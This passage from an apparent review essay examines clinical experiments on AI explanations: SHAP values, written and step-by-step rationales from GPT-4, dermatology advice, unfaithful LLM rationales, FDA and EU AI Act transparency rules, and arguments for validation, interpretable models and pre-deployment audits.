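For an existing model, the simplest approach is to keep the usual explanation and add a few sentences in clinical terms. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before surgery. For each invented patient, they made a decision, saw the system's advice and decided again. The advice showed the result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation.

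The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is 1 when a clinician adopts the advice completely.

| Seniority | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Faculty, the most senior group, gave the bare result the least weight and changed the most. With the interpretation, they followed the advice as closely as the residents did. The differences among fellows could be due to chance. Departments also differed. In emergency medicine, the weight rose from 0.43 with the bare result to 0.83 with the interpretation. Among surgeons, it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be due to chance.

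The experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether clinicians could tell wrong advice from right, so a higher weight of advice is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood and the system recommends 6. With a weight of 0.34, the surgeon would order about 3.4 units, and with a weight of 0.73, about 4.9. The interpretation therefore brings the order closer to the right amount if the patient needs 6 units, but roughly doubles the error if the patient needs 2.

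The clinicians' answers about usability suggest that they did not feel SHAP values required more learning. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the statement that they had to learn a lot before using the system an average of 2.4 when it showed only results, 2.2 when it added SHAP values and 2.3 when it also added the interpretation. Their answers may be a poor guide to how much knowledge they needed, since cardiologists and data scientists have both misread SHAP charts.

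Clinicians never saw the interpretation without the SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done as well with the interpretation alone. It also can't separate the effect of the clinical content from the effect of having sentences to read.

### Text or charts

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate content from format. They explained QCancer's predictions to members of the public and to medical students in three ways: a chart of SHAP values, a chart of Occlusion-1 results, and Occlusion-1 results written as sentences. Occlusion-1 is a simpler method than SHAP. It changes one feature at a time to a healthy reference value and reports how far the predicted risk falls.

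Participants trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more than the SHAP ones and felt they understood them better. But when the researchers compared the Occlusion-1 sentences and chart separately with the SHAP chart, only the sentences did better. Participants therefore seem to have preferred the simpler method largely because some of its explanations were written as text.

The sentences look as if anyone could read them. For the patient with a risk of 31.9 percent, a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily, they attributed these changes to her features:

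| Feature | Change in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age 65 instead of 40 | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index of 30.6 instead of 25 | −2.2 |

These numbers add up to 108 points, more than three times the risk they explain. Each one is correct. QCancer would put the woman's risk at about 1 percent if she could swallow normally, and at about 3 percent if she were 40. But each number is calculated with all her other risk factors unchanged, so together they count the same risk several times. SHAP avoids this by dividing up the total, but its numbers are no longer answers to a simple question, such as how much lower her risk would be if she could swallow normally.

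A reader could also misunderstand the statement that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". It could seem to mean that the patient's risk was about a third higher than it would otherwise have been, when it was nearly thirty times higher. A note above the explanation described how to read the percentages but left out that they should not be added together.

Other comparisons of text and charts give mixed results. Rago and colleagues cite one in which lay people preferred visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than text, and another in which people understood written explanations less well than a dialogue or an interactive display. They also describe an experiment in which showing general practitioners a chart of QCancer's weights increased neither their trust in the model nor their use of its advice. The researchers who ran it wondered whether the doctors had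 found the chart hard to understand. The findings don't show that doctors would have used the model better with sentences, because Rago and colleagues' own participants included medical students but no practising clinicians.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Language models can write a new explanation for every patient. The clinicians in Hou and Wang's survey preferred such free-text rationales to highlighted words, but the survey did not test their decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some worked without support. The others received advice from GPT-4, a model from 2023, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation,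 a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

| Format | Advice correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no support, in percentage points | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

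Only the improvement with step-by-step explanations was clearly more than chance, and it was 7.2 points larger than the improvement with a bare diagnosis. However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it got one more case in 20 right. Radiologists followed about nine in ten of the correct diagnoses, so the extra correct case could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

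Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the others. When they looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. Radiologists were right on 94 percent of those cases with step-by-step explanations, 96 percent with the list of five and 90 percent with the bare diagnosis. This second comparison is the fairest test of the explanation itself, although, as the researchers point out, it leaves out the cases where the support made the most difference.

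The researchers think the steps helped radiologists to recognise flawed advice. The last column of the table supports this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a step-by-step explanation as with hardly any explanation, but noticeably more often when a wrong diagnosis was at the top of a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. These rates are rough, because the wrong advice concerned only a few cases, and not the same ones in each format.

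Radiologists followed correct diagnoses even when the explanation contained errors. With the step-by-step format, they followed 91 percent of the correct diagnoses when the explanation was also correct and 94 percent when it was not. This suggests that they were judging the diagnosis more than the argument for it, just as the intensive-care physicians seem to have looked mainly at the recommended dose.

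### Physicians and lay people judging skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with and without medical training. In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether moles were melanoma or harmless. In the other, 153 primary care physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Everyone judged 12 images with advice from an AI system that was right about 80 percent of the time. The advice came alone, with a heatmap, with similar images, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can process images.

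Written explanations made lay people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

| Lay people's change in accuracy, in percentage points | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Overall, lay people gained 7.7 points with the written explanations and 4.8 with the prediction alone, because ten of the twelve predictions were right. If the effects stayed the same, the explanations would stop being an advantage once the system's accuracy fell below about 58 percent. Lay people also tended to trust the text even when dermatologists had rated it poor.

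Accounts of how the physicians performed differ. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which says the study appeared in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026, emphasises that physicians' accuracy held steady when the advice was wrong. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that they did best with the prediction alone and that written explanations helped them least. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) adds that this difference was not statistically significant.

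In the preprint, physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. After adjustment, the written explanation was 8.1 points worse, but the data are compatible with anything from 21 points worse to 4 points better. The text may have hindered the physicians or made no difference, and there is no sign that it made them more accurate than the prediction alone.

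The claim that physicians resisted wrong advice is weaker than it sounds. Without help, physicians got only 11.5 percent of their first diagnoses right, because the task was hard and they had only a photograph. Lay people, who chose between two answers, started at 70 percent. If physicians were equally inaccurate on the images with wrong advice, accepting every wrong suggestion could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with another does not change accuracy.

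Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were never right when the system was wrong. They found more of them among 320 medical students than among the physicians and took this as evidence that expertise protects people. But the measure mixes deference with lack of skill, because people who know less dermatology will more often miss the images the system gets wrong, whether or not they trust it. A physician who ignored the advice and got 11.5 percent of the images right would miss both of two images with wrong advice 78 percent of the time, and would then count as deferential.

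Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than with no AI support (0.08). A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can ask for a second opinion on those. But the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the system's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis rather than after. Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders.

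### Prose that does not describe the model

In this study, a separate image model made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for it. The image model wrongly predicted melanoma for one harmless but irregular mole. GPT-4V justified the prediction by pointing out that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often, it applied textbook criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see.

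That text could describe the mole fairly and still have no connection with how the image model reached its output. The image model might have relied on the mole's colour, or on a ruler that a dermatologist had placed beside it. GPT-4V had no information about which it was, so it would have written much the same text in either case.

When the same language model makes the diagnosis and explains it, as in the radiology experiment, the explanation may reflect how the model reached the diagnosis. This is not guaranteed, because the model produces the explanation as it does any other text, by predicting plausible words. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision, which makes them little help in verifying its reasoning. In their own experiment, some correct diagnoses came with incorrect explanations. In those cases, GPT-4 reached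 the right answer either by luck or in a way that the text did not describe.

The problem persists in newer models. In Kamalov's 2026 study of dementia reports, small open models were given the attribution scores but were still usually wrong about whether a missing test would change the estimate. Kamalov tested faithfulness directly by comparing these models' claims with what the prediction model did.

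An unfaithful rationale makes a prediction harder for clinicians to check because it is written to make sense. The heatmaps of the biased model that predicted pneumonia from a patient's age highlighted bones instead of lungs, which was a clue to the bias, though most clinicians missed it. A language model given the patient's chart and asked to explain the same prediction would have looked for signs of pneumonia and found a cough, a fever or a raised white cell count. These findings would have been accurate, but they would have given the clinician no clue that the prediction was based on age.

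In the earlier invented example, an odd feature list raised the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 31 percent. If a rationale looks sensible equally often for sound and faulty predictions, the chance stays at 10 percent whether the rationale looks sensible or odd. The clinician spends time reading it and learns nothing about the model, but probably feels more confident.

Even an experienced clinician could not find the fault from medical knowledge alone, because the explanation's statements about the patient are correct. To find it, someone would have to delete the cough and the fever from the record and see that the prediction stayed the same.

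A rationale can still be useful as an argument about the patient. Suppose the rationale is that a mass in the eye and several masses in the liver suggest a cancer that has spread. A radiologist can look at the scans and decide whether that is convincing, regardless of how the language model arrived at it. But a clinician using a prediction about the next 24 hours has to rely partly on the model, so it matters whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the prediction.

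Developers can make prose more faithful by limiting it to statements that software can test, as Kamalov's automatic check of claims about missing tests did. Software could also test a sentence such as "without the fever, the estimated risk would be 12 percent", which any nurse can read. It could not test "the overall picture suggests an early infection", because no change to the patient's data would show whether the model had relied on an overall picture.

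## Who should check the model: clinicians, specialists or validation studies

Someone has to run such tests, judge the results and report them to the people who rely on the model. Showing a list of features beside each prediction leaves much of this work to the clinician. Some researchers would rather rely on validation studies, which compare a model's predictions with what later happened to patients. Machine-learning specialists and physicians could also examine the model together before anyone uses it, so that clinicians have less to check.

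### What American and European rules ask

In the United States, decision support software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets clinicians check its advice and meets other conditions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded such software from the legal definition of a device, and the Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the exclusion. The current version, issued on 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January.

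According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the relevant criterion is that the software's purpose must include enabling health professionals to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient. FDA regulates software that fails to meet the criteria as a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The criterion is therefore a condition for exemption from that regulation and does not ban models that clinicians cannot review.

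According to another law firm, Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should give clinicians relevant information about the patient and other knowns and unknowns.

A feature list doesn't show which patients the developers tested the model on, or which of the current patient's results were missing. Developers could put both on the same screen, and clinicians wouldn't need to know any machine learning to understand them.

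It is harder to say whether a list reveals the "basis" of a recommendation. A list is enough if the basis is only the patient's findings, which a clinician can check against the chart, but not if it includes the step from those findings to the recommendation. The antidepressant prescribers could confirm every item on their lists, but the mistake was in the choice of drug. The wording also refers to what the software is meant to enable, so a developer might satisfy it with a display that clinicians misread.

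A second National Law Review article reports that FDA has removed most of the language that automatically classified software for time-critical decisions as a medical device. FDA will instead consider time pressure and the level of automation when it decides whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. A nurse can read five items during a deterioration alert, but may not have time to find out where each value came from.

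The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output correctly and override it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

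A feature list could help a clinician interpret one output, but it does not show the model's accuracy or its known weaknesses. It may not protect against over-reliance either. In the chest radiograph experiment, boxes around the supposed evidence made physicians quicker to agree with both right and wrong advice. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but they need not be the clinicians at the bedside. A hospital could make a specialist team responsible for understanding the model's limits, although somebody on the ward would still have to be able to disregard an alert.

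### The case for validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to reach these goals, and caution against requiring explanations.

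Part of their argument is that users often cannot tell whether an explanation of one prediction is sensible, so they fall back on an intuition that nothing in the explanation supports. This summary comes from *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), which disagrees with the argument's conclusion. Suppose a heatmap highlights a kidney on a scan. The heatmap shows only where the evidence was. The physician assumes that the kidney's shape affected the output, but the model may have responded to something else in the same area.

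Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mostly a problem with images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Entries in a health record, such as body mass index or blood glucose, have clear meanings. If an explanation highlights those two, a clinician may be able to judge whether the output is sensible.

This is a good reason to treat feature lists separately from heatmaps, but an entry's label can be clearer than its role in the model. "P/F ratio 323" looked like a measurement but was a filled-in average. The hour of a white blood cell count predicted survival better than many people would guess from the words "white cell count". Readers of lists, like readers of heatmaps, have to infer what the explanation leaves out, and familiar words make the omission harder to notice.

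In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues say that post-hoc explanations give readers "ersatz understanding". They define a post-hoc method as one that fits a simple model to the outputs of a complex one. The simple model cannot match the complex one perfectly, or there would be no difference between them. Its reasons are therefore not necessarily the reasons for the prediction, but readers come away thinking they understand the model better.

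Babic and colleagues also see practical problems with explanations. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, which would make a doctor doubt the tool. After a mistake, an inaccurate explanation may lead investigators to the wrong cause, especially if the system has several opaque components that each need their own explanation. Readers also tend to turn scattered reasons into a convincing story, and Babic and colleagues point to the many treatments that doctors once believed in and later abandoned.

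Their definition fits LIME and the linear imitation of the coding network better than it fits Integrated Gradients, which uses the original model's gradients. More faithful methods would solve only part of the problem, because a list can create false understanding even when every score is correct. Models A and B produced the same correct list for a patient with high lactate and fast breathing. A clinician who felt they understood the model from that list could not have said whether the alarm would stop once the breathing settled.

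Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that the FDA approved it and that other experts have scrutinised it. They argue that regulators should therefore ask how an AI system performs in the hands of its intended users, and require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. By 2021, the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices through a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without a trial.

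A trial of this kind would test the display together with the model. If half the clinicians saw a feature list and half did not, the trial could also show whether the list led to better decisions.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness, where they would use a model that is interpretable by design even if it were somewhat less accurate. For example, if a model's estimate of kidney damage determined who received one of a limited number of dialysis machines, patients and regulators would want to know the rules in advance.

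### What a good average can hide

A validation study reports how well a model did across many patients. A model that is right for 95 percent of 900 patients and 50 percent of another 100 is right for 90.5 percent overall. Researchers can find the weak group by measuring the model's accuracy on it separately, but only if they think to check that group.

Even a perfect subgroup analysis could miss the asthma problem. A study of patients who received the same aggressive care would have confirmed the model's low risk estimates, and the harm would have appeared only once hospitals acted on those estimates. A trial could have detected the harm, but some participants might have died, and the physicians who read the rule recognised the danger without one.

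Populations and equipment also change. Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a model's performance can drop severely even at another hospital in the same city, if the staff label data differently or treat different patients. He describes a system that surpassed expert ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during training, but could not grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. He argues that effects found in drug trials are easier to carry over to new settings, provided the trial included all the relevant groups of patients.

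A model may also do well in testing because the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Grote cites a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs. Despite high accuracy, many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

Hospitals can validate a model on their own patients and repeat the validation regularly. This would reveal a drop in accuracy once there was data from enough patients, but not the cause of the drop. It would not help a physician decide about one patient. A physician could not use Stanford's validation study, for example, to identify which of the Epic index's alerts were false.

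Clinicians may also have to defend their decisions, as the interviewees in Toronto pointed out. Grote argues that clinicians can't tell when to override a model unless they know whether its predictors agree with medical knowledge. A physician who knows only that a model is right 90 percent of the time has reason to take its prediction seriously, but no way to judge whether a particular patient is among the other 10 percent.

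These are strong objections to relying on validation alone, but weaker arguments for feature lists. A list can look the same after a model moves to a hospital where it no longer works, and a list of true findings does not show which alerts are false. In the trial with deliberately biased models, heatmaps restored only a small part of the accuracy that clinicians had lost.

Cinà and colleagues see no need to choose between validation and explanation. They argue that every model needs thorough evaluation, and that explanations can help before it begins. Trials are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to discard clinically implausible models beforehand. Developers could use explanations to do this, and clinicians on the ward would not need to read them.

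### Models that are interpretable by design

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) defend interpretability against the philosopher Alex John London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because less accurate models put patients at risk. They reply that patients benefit from a model only through what clinicians do with it. Clinicians may reject an accurate model they cannot understand, and patients then don't benefit from its accuracy.

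To see how this could happen, suppose clinicians are right 75 percent of the time on their own. An opaque model is right 90 percent of the time, but they follow it in only 40 percent of cases. An interpretable model is right 86 percent of the time, and they follow it in 80 percent of cases. If they choose at random when to follow the advice, their decisions will be right 81 percent of the time with the opaque model and about 84 percent with the interpretable one. If they followed both models equally often, the opaque one would lead to more correct decisions.

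The argument therefore depends on whether clinicians follow interpretable models more. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject algorithms they perceived as opaque. The clinical experiments described earlier had mixed results. SHAP values made senior doctors follow advice about blood products more closely, but a feature list hardly changed how closely intensive-care doctors followed advice about fluids. The clinicians in Pavia found an interpretable model harder to understand than a SHAP chart.

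Acceptance alone would also be a poor reason to choose an explanation, since it would favour even a fluent but unfaithful rationale.

Hatherley and colleagues are sceptical of post-hoc explanations. They argue that these add a second source of uncertainty and usually leave out too much to persuade a physician who disagrees with the model. They also distinguish an explanation, which describes how a judgement came about, from a justification, which shows why it is a good one. "Age and blood pressure raised the score" explains a prediction, but justifying it would require showing that those findings warrant predicting that level of risk in this patient.

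The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that hospitals must give up accuracy to use interpretable models. According to Hatherley and colleagues, she argues that simple models can perform as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful features, as medical data often do. Developers who can read a model also notice and fix problems in the data, so the next version may be more accurate. She would allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only after someone has shown that no interpretable model does as well.

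Some results support her. The additive models for pneumonia and for intensive-care notes performed about as well as more complex ones. The linear models that imitated the network for diagnosis codes made many more mistakes than the network did, but this does not refute her, because developers might have been able to build a better interpretable model.

Grote also favours interpretability by design, but he doubts that regression models or decision trees can replace neural networks for images, so he favours networks with interpretable parts. Barnett and colleagues built one in 2021 that predicts whether lesions on mammograms are malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and the network learned typical patterns from them. For a new image, it highlights the relevant region and bases its estimate on how closely the region resembles those patterns.

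Radiologists had an AUC of 0.91 on this task, and the network scored about seven points lower. Grote notes that it's unclear how an unconstrained network would have done, so the effect of interpretability on accuracy is unknown. The design's effect on diagnostic errors also remains untested. He also points out that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues observed information overload even with quite simple interpretable models. An open model allows a thorough check, but only by someone with the time and skill to do it.

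### Examining the model before use

In the pneumonia project, researchers found the asthma rule and doctors explained it, and neither group could have diagnosed the model's problem alone. They did this work once for the whole model, before it affected any patient.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used a similar division of labour for neural networks in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*. They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. The audit combined three kinds of work:

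1. A generative model altered photographs of skin so that a classifier's output changed. Each altered image was a counterfactual explanation.
2. Dermatologists compared the images and described the medically meaningful differences between them.
3. The researchers used these descriptions to work out which features the classifiers relied on.

The classifiers responded to the pattern of pigment in a lesion, as dermatologists do. But they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not affect the diagnosis.

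Unlike many of the tests described earlier, this approach does not require anyone to suspect a particular shortcut first. The software produced the differences and the physicians only had to recognise them. The dermatologists could do this without understanding the networks, and the computer scientists did not need to know which signs of melanoma are genuine. However, the audit will miss any feature that the generative model cannot draw, and if two features change together, the physicians may not know which one mattered.

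A hospital could adapt the idea to patient records. For each of a thousand patients, software could look for the smallest changes to the record that would move the patient across the alarm threshold, and analysts could count how often each feature changed. Physicians would review a single page of results for the whole model. If removing a priest's visit from the record cancelled the alarm for many patients, the physicians would see that on the page, even if none of them had come across such a case on a ward.

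Developers have used simpler tests on records. Grote describes how Tomašev and colleagues (2019) checked whether a network that predicts acute kidney injury within 48 hours could also predict known biomarkers of the condition. They also set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the output changed. Grote considers these useful sanity checks but not a guarantee, because the network had so many inputs. Physicians also cannot always tell whether an unfamiliar pattern is spurious, since medical knowledge is incomplete.

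A project in Queensland has put parts of this into practice. Researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, worked with a colleague from the intensive care unit of Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane on a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They compared explanation methods on the model, then took a prototype to clinicians before a planned pilot. Those sessions tested how clinicians responded to the explanations and did not check the model for shortcuts.

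### Fourteen clinicians and two lists for the same alert

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, held between February and July 2024. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The clinicians looked at the cases of two patients for whom the tool had correctly predicted deterioration. For each patient, two explanation methods had produced separate lists of the three main factors.

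For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top, while the second left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. These disagreements did not much concern the clinicians as long as the alerts were accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and some pointed out that different evidence often leads doctors to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

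This attitude makes sense for an alarm, because a nurse who goes to the bedside can measure the patient's breathing and no longer needs the list. It makes less sense for a low score, which gives nobody a reason to check the patient. For example, the troponin model's falsely reassuring 9 percent would not have set off an alert.

The interviews also cannot show how clinicians react to a bad list beside a wrong prediction, because the clinicians saw only correct predictions. On a ward, nobody knows yet whether a new alert is accurate, so clinicians can reasonably ignore disagreements between lists only if someone else has validated the alerts by measuring how often they are right.

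The researchers conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians trust it. That is plausible, but none of the 14 participants had used the tool over time. Eleven had experience only with decision support that did not use AI, and the other three had no experience with computer-based tools.

Their requests are consistent with a smaller role for the clinician. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Nine mentioned information beyond vital signs, such as the patient's history and other illnesses, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. These counts include only people who raised each point, so the others may have agreed without mentioning it.

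### What would be left for the clinician

After a joint audit, the display could show a short list, the inputs unavailable for this patient, and any weaknesses the auditors had found. Babic and colleagues suggest also letting users change the inputs and see the new output. A nurse could then enter normal breathing for a patient with high lactate and see whether the risk fell to 14 percent, as in Model A, or 21 percent, as in Model B. The display would need a warning that the new output does not predict the effect of a treatment.

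Clinicians would also need a way to report odd cases. Cinà and colleagues argue that individual users can help find faults that affect the whole model. One odd list is weak evidence, and the physician who sees it rarely has the means to investigate, but an analyst who receives many reports can look for a pattern.

In the earlier invented example, 130 of every 1,000 predictions came with an odd list, and 40 of those 130 rested on faulty grounds. If clinicians reported one odd list in ten, 20,000 predictions would produce 260 reports, and about 80 would involve real faults. If 30 reports named the same feature, the analyst could delete it from those 30 records, rerun the model and ask a physician what the feature might stand for. The clinicians would have contributed medical knowledge without having to work out what was wrong.

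Reports would not reveal faults behind sensible lists, which were the majority in the same example. To find them, the specialists would also have to check a random sample of ordinary predictions, using tests that could detect such faults.

They would also have to repeat the audit when the hospital retrained the model or changed how staff record data. A small hospital may have nobody who can do an audit, and a vendor may not allow outsiders to run its model on edited records. Several hospitals that use the same product could share an audit, but each would have to check the model on its own patients, because a shortcut that is harmless at one hospital may fail at another.
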